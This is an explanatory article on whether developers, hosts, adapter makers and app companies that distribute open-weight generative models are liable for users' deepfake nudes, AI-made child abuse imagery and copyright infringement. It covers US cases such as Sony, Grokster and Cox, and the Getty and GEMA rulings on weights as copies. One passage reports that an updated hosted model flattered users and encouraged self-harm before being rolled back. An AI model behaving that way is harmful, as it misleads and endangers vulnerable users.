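# Legal liability of open model distributors for harmful content made by users

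## What is an open model, and who can be blamed for what it makes?

Several companies that train generative AI models, which produce text, images or video on request, publish the models as files that anyone can download. Many people use them for ordinary purposes, but some make fake nudes of classmates or sexual images of children. The person who makes such an image often commits a crime. It is far less clear whether the company that trained the model, the hobbyist who adapted it, or the website that hosted it is also liable. Few courts have ruled on the question, so much of the legal argument relies on analogies with older products and services.

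### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A generative model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer repeatedly compares the model's output with real examples and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Anyone who has the file of trained weights and a suitable computer can run the model without further help from the developer.

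An *open-weight model* has weights that the public can download. People often call these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and the training process. Leaving these out limits what researchers can learn about a model but does little to reduce misuse, because the weights are enough to misuse it.

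*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on new data to change what it can do, at a small fraction of the original cost. Hobbyists favour a cheap form of it, the *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) *adapter*, a small add-on file that stores a correction to the original weights without changing them. Suppose one layer of a model is a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of numbers, W. Retraining the whole layer means producing a million new numbers. An adapter stores two thin grids, U (1,000 by 8) and V (8 by 1,000), and the software runs the layer as W + UV. Multiplying U by V gives a correction for every number in W, yet the file holds only 16,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as W.

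An adapter file is quick to train and easy to share, but it works only on top of the model it was made for. It can specialise a model in a drawing style, in nudity, or in one person's face and body. Training one to reproduce a person takes very few photographs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the spread of personalised fakes partly to DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from September 2022 that needed three to five pictures of its subject.

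### What the publisher of weights gives up

Two image models from 2022 show how much preventing misuse depends on who runs the software. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April, kept the weights on its own servers and required users to register. It blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, screened the finished images, suspended suspicious accounts and fixed problems as they appeared. Researchers still got some sexual images past these checks, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual fakes of particular people.

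Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August of the same year with open weights, a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. The filter was separate software that ran alongside the model, so anyone who downloaded the package could switch it off by editing the code. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.x became the dominant tools for generating *nonconsensual intimate imagery* (NCII), meaning real or generated sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Openness alone may not explain the difference from OpenAI's model, because OpenAI had also filtered sexual content out of its training data, while Stability AI had used weakly filtered web data.

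*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the operator of a hosted model can log requests, limit their number, block users and shut down misuse. The publisher of a model's weights can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine, and cannot recall the copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A publisher can make a model harder to find by deleting its own copy, but every earlier download keeps working, and its owner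 can pass it on. The developer can then rely only on what it did before release, including any safeguards it trained into the weights, which later fine-tuning can weaken or remove.

An operator with these powers may not use them well. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI, began using its image editor on photographs of real people, and Grok produced as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. But xAI could change the service for everyone, which no publisher of weights can do.

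Publishing weights has advantages, and most of them come from the developer's loss of control. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anybody. A small firm can build on a strong model without paying to train one, which widens competition in a market led by a few rich companies. Speakers of languages that the large developers neglect can adapt a model to their own needs, and a vendor cannot change or withdraw a local copy. Some safety research needs direct access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, with making independent research possible on a system close to the best of its time. Some advocates of open models have a stake in them (Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, publishes open models, and Solaiman works at Hugging Face), but the advantages are easy enough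 to verify. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. The agency also advised the government to build the capacity to monitor such models and to act as they grew more capable.

### How much harm is there?

The figures that people quote most come from the CyberTipline, the US reporting line for child sexual exploitation, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. It received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025 NCMEC first announced more than 1.5 million, though NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) added that 1.1 million of these came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on. The current version of NCMEC's *Generative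 AI (GAI)* gives "more than 400,000" for 2025, roughly what is left without Amazon's reports. NCMEC sorts them as follows:

- more than 200,000 that have some link to generative AI but too little detail to show how anyone used it
- more than 145,000 about users who engaged with or altered an existing abuse file with AI, without a text prompt
- more than 30,000 about users who tried to generate abuse material by uploading a file and typing a prompt
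- more than 12,000 about abuse material that companies found in their training data
- more than 7,000 about users who generated or possessed AI-made *child sexual abuse material* (CSAM)
- more than 3,000 about other uses, such as exploitation through chat.

Under 2% of the reports fit the popular idea of the problem, which is people making or holding AI-generated abuse images. Half of the reports cannot be classified. Each report is a tip, and several tips may concern one victim or one image. Childlight, a child-safety institute, warns that reporting practices can make the totals look like a surge in AI-generated material, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

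None of these categories separates open models from hosted ones. The totals probably overrepresent hosted services, because a company can report only what it sees. Images that someone makes with a model at home go unreported until they turn up somewhere else.

Counts of images and victims are smaller and more reliable. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, and NCMEC says more than 275 direct victims were identified in 2024 and 2025. Many of the offenders knew the child. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that searches for abuse material and has it taken down, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The figures for adults are older and less precise. The websites of 34 services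 that make sexual fakes had 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, according to the research firm Graphika.

Nobody has a figure for how much of this comes from open models. Casper and colleagues, drawing on the Internet Watch Foundation and others, describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. This is fairly strong evidence that open weights contribute a great deal to this kind of harm, though the Grok episode is equally good evidence that closing the weights does not end it.

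### The chain from developer to victim

Kamachee and colleagues describe how an open model comes to be used to make fake sexual images. A *developer* trains the model and releases it. A *host*, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores it and offers it for download. A *modifier* fine-tunes it and uploads the result, which others may modify and upload again. Somebody builds an application on top so that people with no technical skill can use it, and a user makes the image. A user with some skill can skip the application and run the model on their own computer. Kamachee and colleagues call the developer and host stages bottlenecks because there are few developers and hosts but a great many users. Anyone who makes weights available to others is a *distributor*, whether they trained, altered or only stored them.

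A simple invented case helps to keep these people apart.

| Party | Role | What the party does | What it can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | Trains an image model and publishes the weights | Its own download page |
| B | Modifier, a hobbyist | Trains a LoRA adapter that makes A's model good at nudity, and uploads it | Its own upload |
| C | Host | Stores A's model and B's adapter for download | Both files on its site, though no copies elsewhere |
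| D | Application company | Runs the model and the adapter on its own servers behind a simple app | Every request and every picture |
| E | User | Uploads a photograph of F and receives a fake nude | Whether to make and share it |
| F | Victim | Nothing | Nothing |

D's app is a *nudification tool*, software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Although the model is open, D runs it as a hosted service, so D can log, filter and block requests, which A can no longer do. If E instead downloads the files from C and runs the model at home, D is not involved and nobody else sees what E does.

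Some companies fit more than one row. Civitai, for example, hosts models, displays the images that people make, and reported that users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters on its site in 2024. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, observe that an original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification, while a modifier may know too little about the underlying model to see the risks of changing it. A can truthfully say that it never made a model for undressing people, while B can say that A did most of the work.

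### Direct, secondary, strict

E made the picture, so E is *directly* liable, meaning responsible for E's own wrong. *Secondary liability* is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. To hold A, B, C or D secondarily liable, F must first establish what E did wrong and then show a legally recognised link to it. Depending on the field, that link may be knowing help, profit combined with the power to stop the wrong, or *inducement*, which means actively encouraging others to use a tool unlawfully. The difficult cases involve *dual-use tools*, which have both lawful and unlawful uses. A's model is plainly one. D has a weaker case for calling the app dual-use, although D could point to customers who undress pictures of themselves.

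Suppliers can also be directly liable for their own conduct, such as selling a dangerous product or breaking a statute that bans supplying a certain tool. These cases differ a good deal in what F or a prosecutor must prove about the supplier's state of mind.

Under *strict liability*, a producer must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it didn't intend the harm, didn't know about the defect and wasn't careless. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies a no-fault rule of this kind to software that a business supplies commercially.

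*Negligence* is carelessness that causes harm. F would have to show that A owed F a duty of care, that A did less than a reasonable developer would have done, and that this failure caused the injury. Much depends on what A could foresee. Kamachee and colleagues argue that anyone who openly releases a capable video model without filtering its training data or adding other safeguards "foreseeably" contributes to harm that the developer could have reduced. No court has adopted the researchers' argument. A would reply that B and E's own deliberate choices caused the harm.

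*Intent* is the most demanding standard and the usual one for serious crimes. A person intends a result if they aim at it or, in many legal systems, if they act while nearly certain that it will follow. Knowing that some stranger will misuse a popular tool is normally not enough.

Money also affects whom claimants sue. E may well be a teenager with no assets, B may be known only by a username, and D may be a company that nobody can find. A has a name, an address and investors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, rewards claimants for pursuing the richest party, who may not be the most culpable. Being the easiest party to sue doesn't make A liable.

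A's licence may well forbid what E did. That term binds the people who accept the licence, and A can sue them if they break it and A finds out. But F never agreed to the licence, and two parties cannot sign away the claims of a third, so the term does not by itself protect A against F. The term also does not seem to deter many users. Of ten popular open video models that Kamachee and colleagues examined, five had licences that prohibit NCII. One of the five, Stable Video Diffusion, has two sections on the subject in its licence, yet it drew 46% of the search hits for these models in three sexual forums on Reddit, against 24% in three general ones. (Search hits are a crude measure, and not all sexual content is nonconsensual.) The term can help A as evidence that A did not encourage the misuse, though a judge may give it less weight if A advertised the model for the prohibited use.

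## When does US copyright law hold toolmakers responsible for their users?

US courts now hold a toolmaker responsible for its users' infringement mainly when it intended them to infringe, so A's advertising could decide a copyright case as evidence of intent. The rule comes from cases about video recorders, file-sharing software and internet connections. None involved AI, but they are the closest US law comes to a settled rule on dual-use tools, and judges have begun to apply them to AI companies.

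The Copyright Act has no express rule on liability for somebody else's infringement, so judges made the rules. *Contributory infringement* covers a supplier who intends people to infringe with its product or service. *Vicarious infringement* covers someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the power to stop it. Both are kinds of secondary liability, so the claimant must also prove that a user infringed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a successful claimant can collect between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

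### The video recorder and the file-sharing program

In *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder over what its buyers recorded. Some buyers might copy films to sell, but others recorded programmes to watch later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a patent owner can sue someone who supplies a part made especially for an infringing machine, but not someone who sells a *staple article*, meaning an ordinary product with real lawful uses, such as screws. Otherwise, the owner of a patent on one machine could stop the sale of screws, which the patent doesn't cover. The Court did not want to give the studios that kind of control over video recorders, so it held that selling a product is not contributory infringement if the product is "capable of substantial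 noninfringing uses".

The word "capable" lets a seller rely on what people could do with the product as well as on what most of them do. It is less clear how much lawful use counts as substantial. Justice Breyer later put the authorised recordings in *Sony* at about 9% of the total, and thought that a similar share of lawful files would protect a file-sharing program. Two justices joined him, but Justice Ginsburg and two others found the evidence of lawful use in the file-sharing case too weak. The disagreement hardly matters for a general image model, which people use to make many lawful pictures, but it could matter for a narrow one.

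The file-sharing case was *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and another company gave away software that let people swap files directly between their computers, and most of what people swapped was copyrighted music and film. No central server handled the files, so the companies had little ability to watch or stop the copying, much like a publisher of weights. The Court still held that a jury could find them liable for inducement, whatever lawful uses the software had, because the record companies and studios had evidence of intent. The defendants had courted former users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for piracy, had made no effort to filter out infringing files, and earned more as use of the software grew.

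The Court added that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough without other evidence of intent. So a developer does not induce infringement merely by not filtering its training data, although that omission could support a case alongside emails or advertisements that suggest intent.

### Knowledge is not enough

Many lower courts went further and held a supplier liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it, even if it hadn't encouraged anyone to infringe. Under that test, Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, lost a billion-dollar verdict.

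According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor to trace illegally shared music to particular internet connections. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. Cox responded to repeated notices with warnings and suspensions, and a subscriber could lose service after 13 notices. The record companies said Cox permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. The jury found wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, a little under $100,000 a work.

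The Supreme Court reversed on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, as in *Grokster*, or that the service is *tailored to infringement*, which means that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done nothing to encourage piracy, and internet access has lawful uses. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe and does too little about it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the law professor Tyler Ochoa reads the majority as apparently rejecting the old test of knowledge plus material contribution.

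Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without explaining why. *Grokster* had expressly left room for other kinds of fault-based liability. She would have considered whether Cox aided and abetted its subscribers, which requires an intention to help the wrong succeed. Cox would still have won under that test, because each notice identified only a connection, and Cox could not tell who in the household, hospital or dormitory was using it. But she objected that the majority's rule would let a provider safely sell a connection to a customer who says that another provider cut him off for piracy.

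Sotomayor also argued that Congress had given providers a reason to act against repeat infringers by offering a *safe harbour* (a defence for providers that follow certain procedures). She said this defence is of little use to a provider that faces no liability. The majority answered that a statute creating a defence does not create the liability it defends against.

The disagreement makes little difference to A, which never learns who is running its model and would probably win under either opinion. It matters more to a host or app company that gets complaints about particular files or customers.

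*Cox* has already changed litigation over AI. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein had allowed the *New York Times* to proceed with a contributory claim against OpenAI and Microsoft, partly because a chatbot's operator has a continuing relationship with its users, while Sony had no contact with people after they bought a recorder. After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the claim and the newspaper dropped it, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits. Judge Stein then refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints, according to the blog's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). These events suggest that well-funded claimants think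 arguments based on knowledge alone are unlikely to succeed, though neither event is a ruling that *Cox* protects AI developers.

### Profit and control

Vicarious liability requires neither knowledge nor intent. Courts have imposed it on the owner of a venue where musicians performed music without permission, because the owner could stop the performance and made money from the crowd. A landlord who collects a fixed rent and does not supervise the tenant is less likely to be liable. Napster ran a central index of its users' files and could block users, and in 2001 a federal appeals court found it likely to be vicariously liable.

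The record companies also won on vicarious liability at Cox's trial. The appeals court reversed that part of the verdict because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox did not profit directly from the infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, so its 2026 decision leaves the law on vicarious liability unchanged.

A publisher of weights will usually escape vicarious liability because it has no control over downloaded copies. A recent case about other AI software supports this view. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, book authors allege that the chipmaker gave customers scripts for downloading The Pile, a dataset containing pirated books. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim in May 2026, with permission to try again, because the plaintiffs had described NVIDIA's control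 over its own tools but no legal right or practical ability to stop customers from getting or using the books. They had also failed to show that access to The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA.

A claimant might answer that A's licence lets A withdraw permission from anyone who infringes. That gives A a legal right of a sort, but in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007) the federal appeals court for the western states also required the practical ability to stop an infringement, and A has no means of finding the infringers. Giving the model away also makes it harder to prove that A profits directly, although A may sell commercial licences or related services.

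A claimant must prove infringement as well as control. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors argued that Meta was vicariously liable because every output of its LLaMA language models infringed their books. The judge dismissed the claim in November 2023 because the authors had not identified any output that resembled their books.

### A general model and an adapter for one character

Suppose B's adapter draws a film studio's cartoon character instead of nudes, and E sells the pictures. A's underlying model is still a general tool with many lawful uses, so it is not tailored to infringement. To hold A liable, the studio would have to show that A encouraged people to copy the character.

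*Disney v. MiniMax* suggests what might count as inducement. MiniMax runs Hailuo, a hosted image and video generator that it marketed as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The studios allege that it filled its advertisements with well-known characters and paid Instagram users to promote the service with more of them. In May 2026 a federal judge in California held that this was enough for an inducement claim to proceed, as Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the studios still have to prove them. The argument does not depend on hosting. If A launched an open model with the same advertisements, it would face much the same claim.

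Advertising that names artists is harder to assess, because copyright protects particular pictures and sufficiently distinctive characters but not a style in general. The slogan "Paint like this illustrator" may therefore encourage something lawful. The case against A would be stronger if the advertisement showed a near copy of one of the illustrator's paintings, or if A knew that using the name tended to produce one.

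B is at greater risk of liability than A. NVIDIA had argued that its software was a general-purpose platform and so could not be tailored to infringement. Loeb & Loeb report that Judge Tigar considered the download scripts separately, because the authors suing NVIDIA alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. He let the contributory claim proceed on that theory and on inducement. He also rejected NVIDIA's argument that inducement requires advertising. Writing and distributing code that fetches copyrighted files could itself be active encouragement.

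If courts treat adapters as Judge Tigar treated the scripts in *Nazemian*, B can't rely on the lawful uses of A's model and would have to defend the adapter on the basis of its own uses. The analogy is imperfect, because the scripts allegedly did one thing with one dataset, while people can use a character adapter to make parodies or commentary, some of which is fair use. B's download page could well be decisive, since sample pictures that copy scenes from the film would look a lot like encouragement to infringe. An adapter for an artist's style should be easier to defend, because more of what people make with it will be lawful.

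C, the host, stores a large library of mostly lawful files and does not encourage infringement merely by offering them. Its position is less clear if it ignores a complaint about B's adapter. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, decided six days after *Cox*, a photographer alleged that he had sent more than 100 takedown notices and that Twitter had done nothing. The court let all his copyright claims proceed, and distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) concludes that a platform with an active compliance programme is safer than one alleged to have ignored specific notices. This seems sensible as advice to clients, but the footnote is hard to reconcile with *Cox*, where the majority stated that knowing about infringement and doing too little about it cannot create liability.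 Another court may well decline to follow the footnote.

C may also be vicariously liable, because it can delete B's file and may profit if popular characters bring in paying members. Hosts have a separate safe harbour if they handle takedown notices properly. At least one suit already names a host. EVOX Productions, which owns a large library of car photographs, is suing Hugging Face along with Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that those three companies asked the court in October to dismiss the claims, which concern about 104,000 photographs.

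D is the easiest target. It can refuse any request and probably charges by the picture, so a studio could argue vicarious infringement without proving intent. In *MiniMax* the judge also let the studios argue that the operator infringed directly. *Cox* helps D only against contributory claims, and its limits there are disputed. In July 2026 the image service Midjourney asked a court to reject Disney's contributory claim as a matter of law. *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) traces this strategy to OpenAI's success. The studios replied in August that *Cox* leaves claims of intentional promotion intact, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The studios are plainly right on that general point, since inducement is one of the two routes the Supreme Court kept, but whether Midjourney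 promoted infringement is a question of evidence.

### The claim against Stability AI

The case closest to A's position is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which a group of artists filed in January 2023 over the open image model Stable Diffusion. The artists first argued that every picture from the model was an unlawful adaptation of its training images. Judge William Orrick doubted this, partly because the artists admitted that the pictures were unlikely to look like any particular training image. They amended their complaint and added a claim for induced infringement.

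On 12 August 2024 Judge Orrick let that claim proceed against Stability AI and against Runway, which had helped develop the model. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), the artists alleged that Stable Diffusion was built to a significant extent on copyrighted works, and that its operation necessarily involves copies or protected elements of them. They also cited a boast by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Judge Orrick found it plausible, on these allegations, that Stability had designed the model to facilitate infringement. He left open whether the claim was really one of inducement or of direct infringement. The answer depended on how the model works and how people other than Stability use it, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed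 Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

This ruling is relevant to developers of open models, but it supports claimants less than it first appears to. Judge Orrick decided only that the allegations justified further investigation, and he did so 19 months before *Cox*. The artists must now fit their claim into one of the two routes to liability that *Cox* left open. Mostaque's remark described what the model could do and didn't directly invite anyone to copy a painting, though a jury might think that customers would read it as an invitation. The artists could instead argue that the model is tailored to infringement because every use of it involves a copy. That argument depends on the disputed idea that the weights contain copies of the training images. If they don't, the artists would have to explain how Stable Diffusion is tailored to infringement when people make so many lawful pictures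 with it.

An answer is some way off. On 28 September 2026, Judge Orrick granted the artists' request for more time. The hearing on class certification and summary judgment is now set for 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At summary judgment, a judge looks at the evidence and decides whether there is anything for a jury to try.

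### A stricter rule for tools that break digital locks

Congress has written a harsher rule for one class of tools. Section 1201 of the copyright statute (17 U.S.C. 1201), which dates from 1998, prohibits supplying tools for *circumvention*, meaning tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works. A tool falls under the ban if any one of these is true:

- its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention
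- it has only a limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention
- its supplier markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with somebody who does.

Under *Sony*, a product with substantial lawful uses can generally be sold without liability for users' infringement unless the seller encourages it. Section 1201 can make a tool illegal because of what its maker primarily designed it to do, even if it has lawful uses, and the claimant does not have to prove that any user infringed a copyright.

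In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs, and even from linking to copies elsewhere. The court did so even though the magazine had not written the program and had no control over what readers did with their copies. Supporters of DeCSS had also pointed out that people needed it to play their own discs on computers running Linux, but this did not change the outcome.

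An ordinary image model doesn't break digital locks, so section 1201 does not apply to A's model or to B's adapter. The section also leaves contributory and vicarious liability unchanged. But a legislature could copy its approach for other dangerous tools. Under a similar ban on tools for making fake nudes of real people, A's general model would probably be lawful. B could argue that an adapter for nudity has legitimate uses in art and adult entertainment. D would struggle to defend its app, which exists to undress people in photographs.

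### Judging a tool by the safer alternatives

One proposed reform would drop the staple-article rule for generative AI and make liability depend on what the developer could have done better. It borrows from product liability the idea of a *reasonable alternative design*, a safer design that was feasible at acceptable cost when the developer supplied the product. Besides the model's design, courts would consider whether the developer had attacked its own model before release to find weaknesses, filtered prompts and outputs, and cut off repeat infringers. Refusing to let outside researchers test the model might also count against the developer.

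The argument for the change is that the existing rules reward developers for cutting contact with their users. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can correct problems, but its contact with users makes it look responsible for what they do. If it instead publishes the weights and has no further contact with users, it looks like Sony selling a video recorder. *Cox* has since reduced this difference, because a continuing relationship and knowledge of infringement are no longer enough for contributory liability. The difference remains in vicarious infringement, where the power to stop a user still counts against a company that has it.

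General-purpose tools would do badly under such a test. The more things a tool can do, the more safeguards a claimant can think of afterwards, and safeguards also restrict lawful users. A filter that refuses to draw a famous character will also refuse a parody. Even the Betamax might not have survived in a useful form. Justice Blackmun, dissenting in *Sony*, suggested that Sony might be able to build a recorder that broadcasters could jam. That would have been a feasible alternative design, but a much less useful recorder. Courts would also have to decide what was reasonable at a particular date in a field that changes within months and where developers keep their methods secret.

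Open weights raise a further difficulty, because A can take precautions only before release. If a court treated "keep the model on your own servers" as a reasonable alternative design, almost any open release could be a breach. If it didn't, A would have fewer duties than competitors that host their models, which is roughly the imbalance the reform is supposed to fix. Lower courts can't now adopt the test for contributory infringement, because *Cox* confines them to inducement and tailoring, but Congress could. The Congressional Research Service says that if Congress dislikes the result in *Cox*, it could amend the Copyright Act to define material contribution or the necessary level of knowledge.

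### Harms other than copying

*Cox* helps A in a copyright suit, but it does not automatically protect A from a claim by F, the woman in the fake nude. The U.S. Supreme Court was interpreting one federal statute, the Copyright Act. Justice Thomas reasoned that Congress normally creates secondary liability expressly, and he was unwilling to extend rules that judges had added to the Act. That reasoning does not bind a state court developing its own negligence law, or a court applying a statute that expressly bans supplying a tool.

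The staple-article rule also has a purpose specific to patents and copyrights, which is to stop the owner of one monopoly from gaining control over a separate product. F has no monopoly to extend. She will often have no copyright claim, because the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, and nobody has a copyright in her face or body. If E used a selfie F took, she could perhaps sue E for copying it, but copying poorly describes what E did to her.

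Judges may still borrow from these cases. Sotomayor drew on decisions about gun makers and social media companies when she analysed Cox's intent, and a judge in a case about fake nudes could likewise draw on *Cox*. The comparison would be most useful to A if F accused it of helping E, and much less useful if F claimed that A's product was defective, since strict liability does not depend on intent.

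## Is a file of model weights itself an unlawful copy?

A can be liable for inducement or vicarious infringement only if E has infringed a copyright. But if A's file of weights already contains a copyrighted work, the owner can sue A regardless of what E did. A would be distributing a copy by publishing the file, which is direct infringement. Direct infringement is subject to strict liability in US law, so *Cox*, which focuses on intent, would not protect A. C, which stores the file, and anyone who uploads it again could be liable for the same reason. Courts in England and Germany have reached opposite results, while US judges have ruled only on whether such claims may proceed.

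### How a model can contain a book

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and then picks one, usually with some randomness. The model has *memorised* a passage if training made the passage's tokens so probable that the model can reproduce it. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that the weights store statistical relationships learned from the training data. Nobody could open the file and read the passage there.

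Researchers can test for memorisation by giving a model the opening words of a passage and looking at the probability of each token that really comes next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the model will continue the passage word for word. Here is the arithmetic for a continuation of 50 tokens, on the simplifying assumption that all 50 are equally probable:

| Probability of each token | Chance of getting all 50 right | Average number of attempts |
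|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% | about 1 |
| 99% | 61% | fewer than 2 |
| 95% | 8% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 50% | about one in a million billion | about a million billion |

Text that a model has not memorised usually has a lower extraction rate than the bottom row. Even a success rate of one in 200 is therefore good evidence of memorisation, although a judge may doubt that a passage which takes 200 attempts to extract is legally "in" the file. Anyone who has the weights can calculate these probabilities directly, so a claimant can investigate an open model more easily than a hosted one.

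*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. When it is given that book's first few words and generates text without randomness, it produces nearly the whole book verbatim. Everyone who downloads the model gets a file from which they can extract the book.

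The evidence for image models is thinner. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, and found about 100 near-copies. They had searched where memorisation was most likely, so an ordinary photographer would probably struggle to find her own picture in the model.

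### England: made from copies, but not a copy

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew its claim about training during the case, so the High Court never decided whether training on unlicensed works infringes copyright. Getty's remaining claim was that Stability had made the weights available for download in the UK, as University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) explains.

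Under English law, a defendant commits *secondary infringement* if it imports, possesses or deals in an *infringing copy* that it knew or had reason to believe was one. Unlike secondary liability in the US cases, this is liability for the defendant's own act. According to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an infringing copy can be an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty relied on that wording. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that it was enough that Stability had copied its photographs to make the weights, and did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored them.

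On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, so these rules can apply to downloaded weights. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* traces this conclusion to related provisions that mention electronic storage and to earlier cases. But the judge rejected the rest of the claim, holding that a model is not an infringing copy merely because its developer used infringing copies to make it (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). The weights had changed during training, but they had never contained the photographs. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

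The judge gave Getty permission to appeal. In the High Court transcript, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she said the issue was a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

A win for Getty would affect far more open models than any finding about memorisation. A model could then be an infringing copy because of how its developer made the weights, even if it stored none of the training pictures. A British company that downloaded such a model for business could also infringe, once it had reason to believe that the developer had trained it on unlicensed works.

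### Germany: songs stored as probabilities

A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The claimant was GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA said GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could repeat them almost verbatim. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* mentions token probabilities "often close to 100%" for memorised content, which would put the lyrics near the top of the table above.

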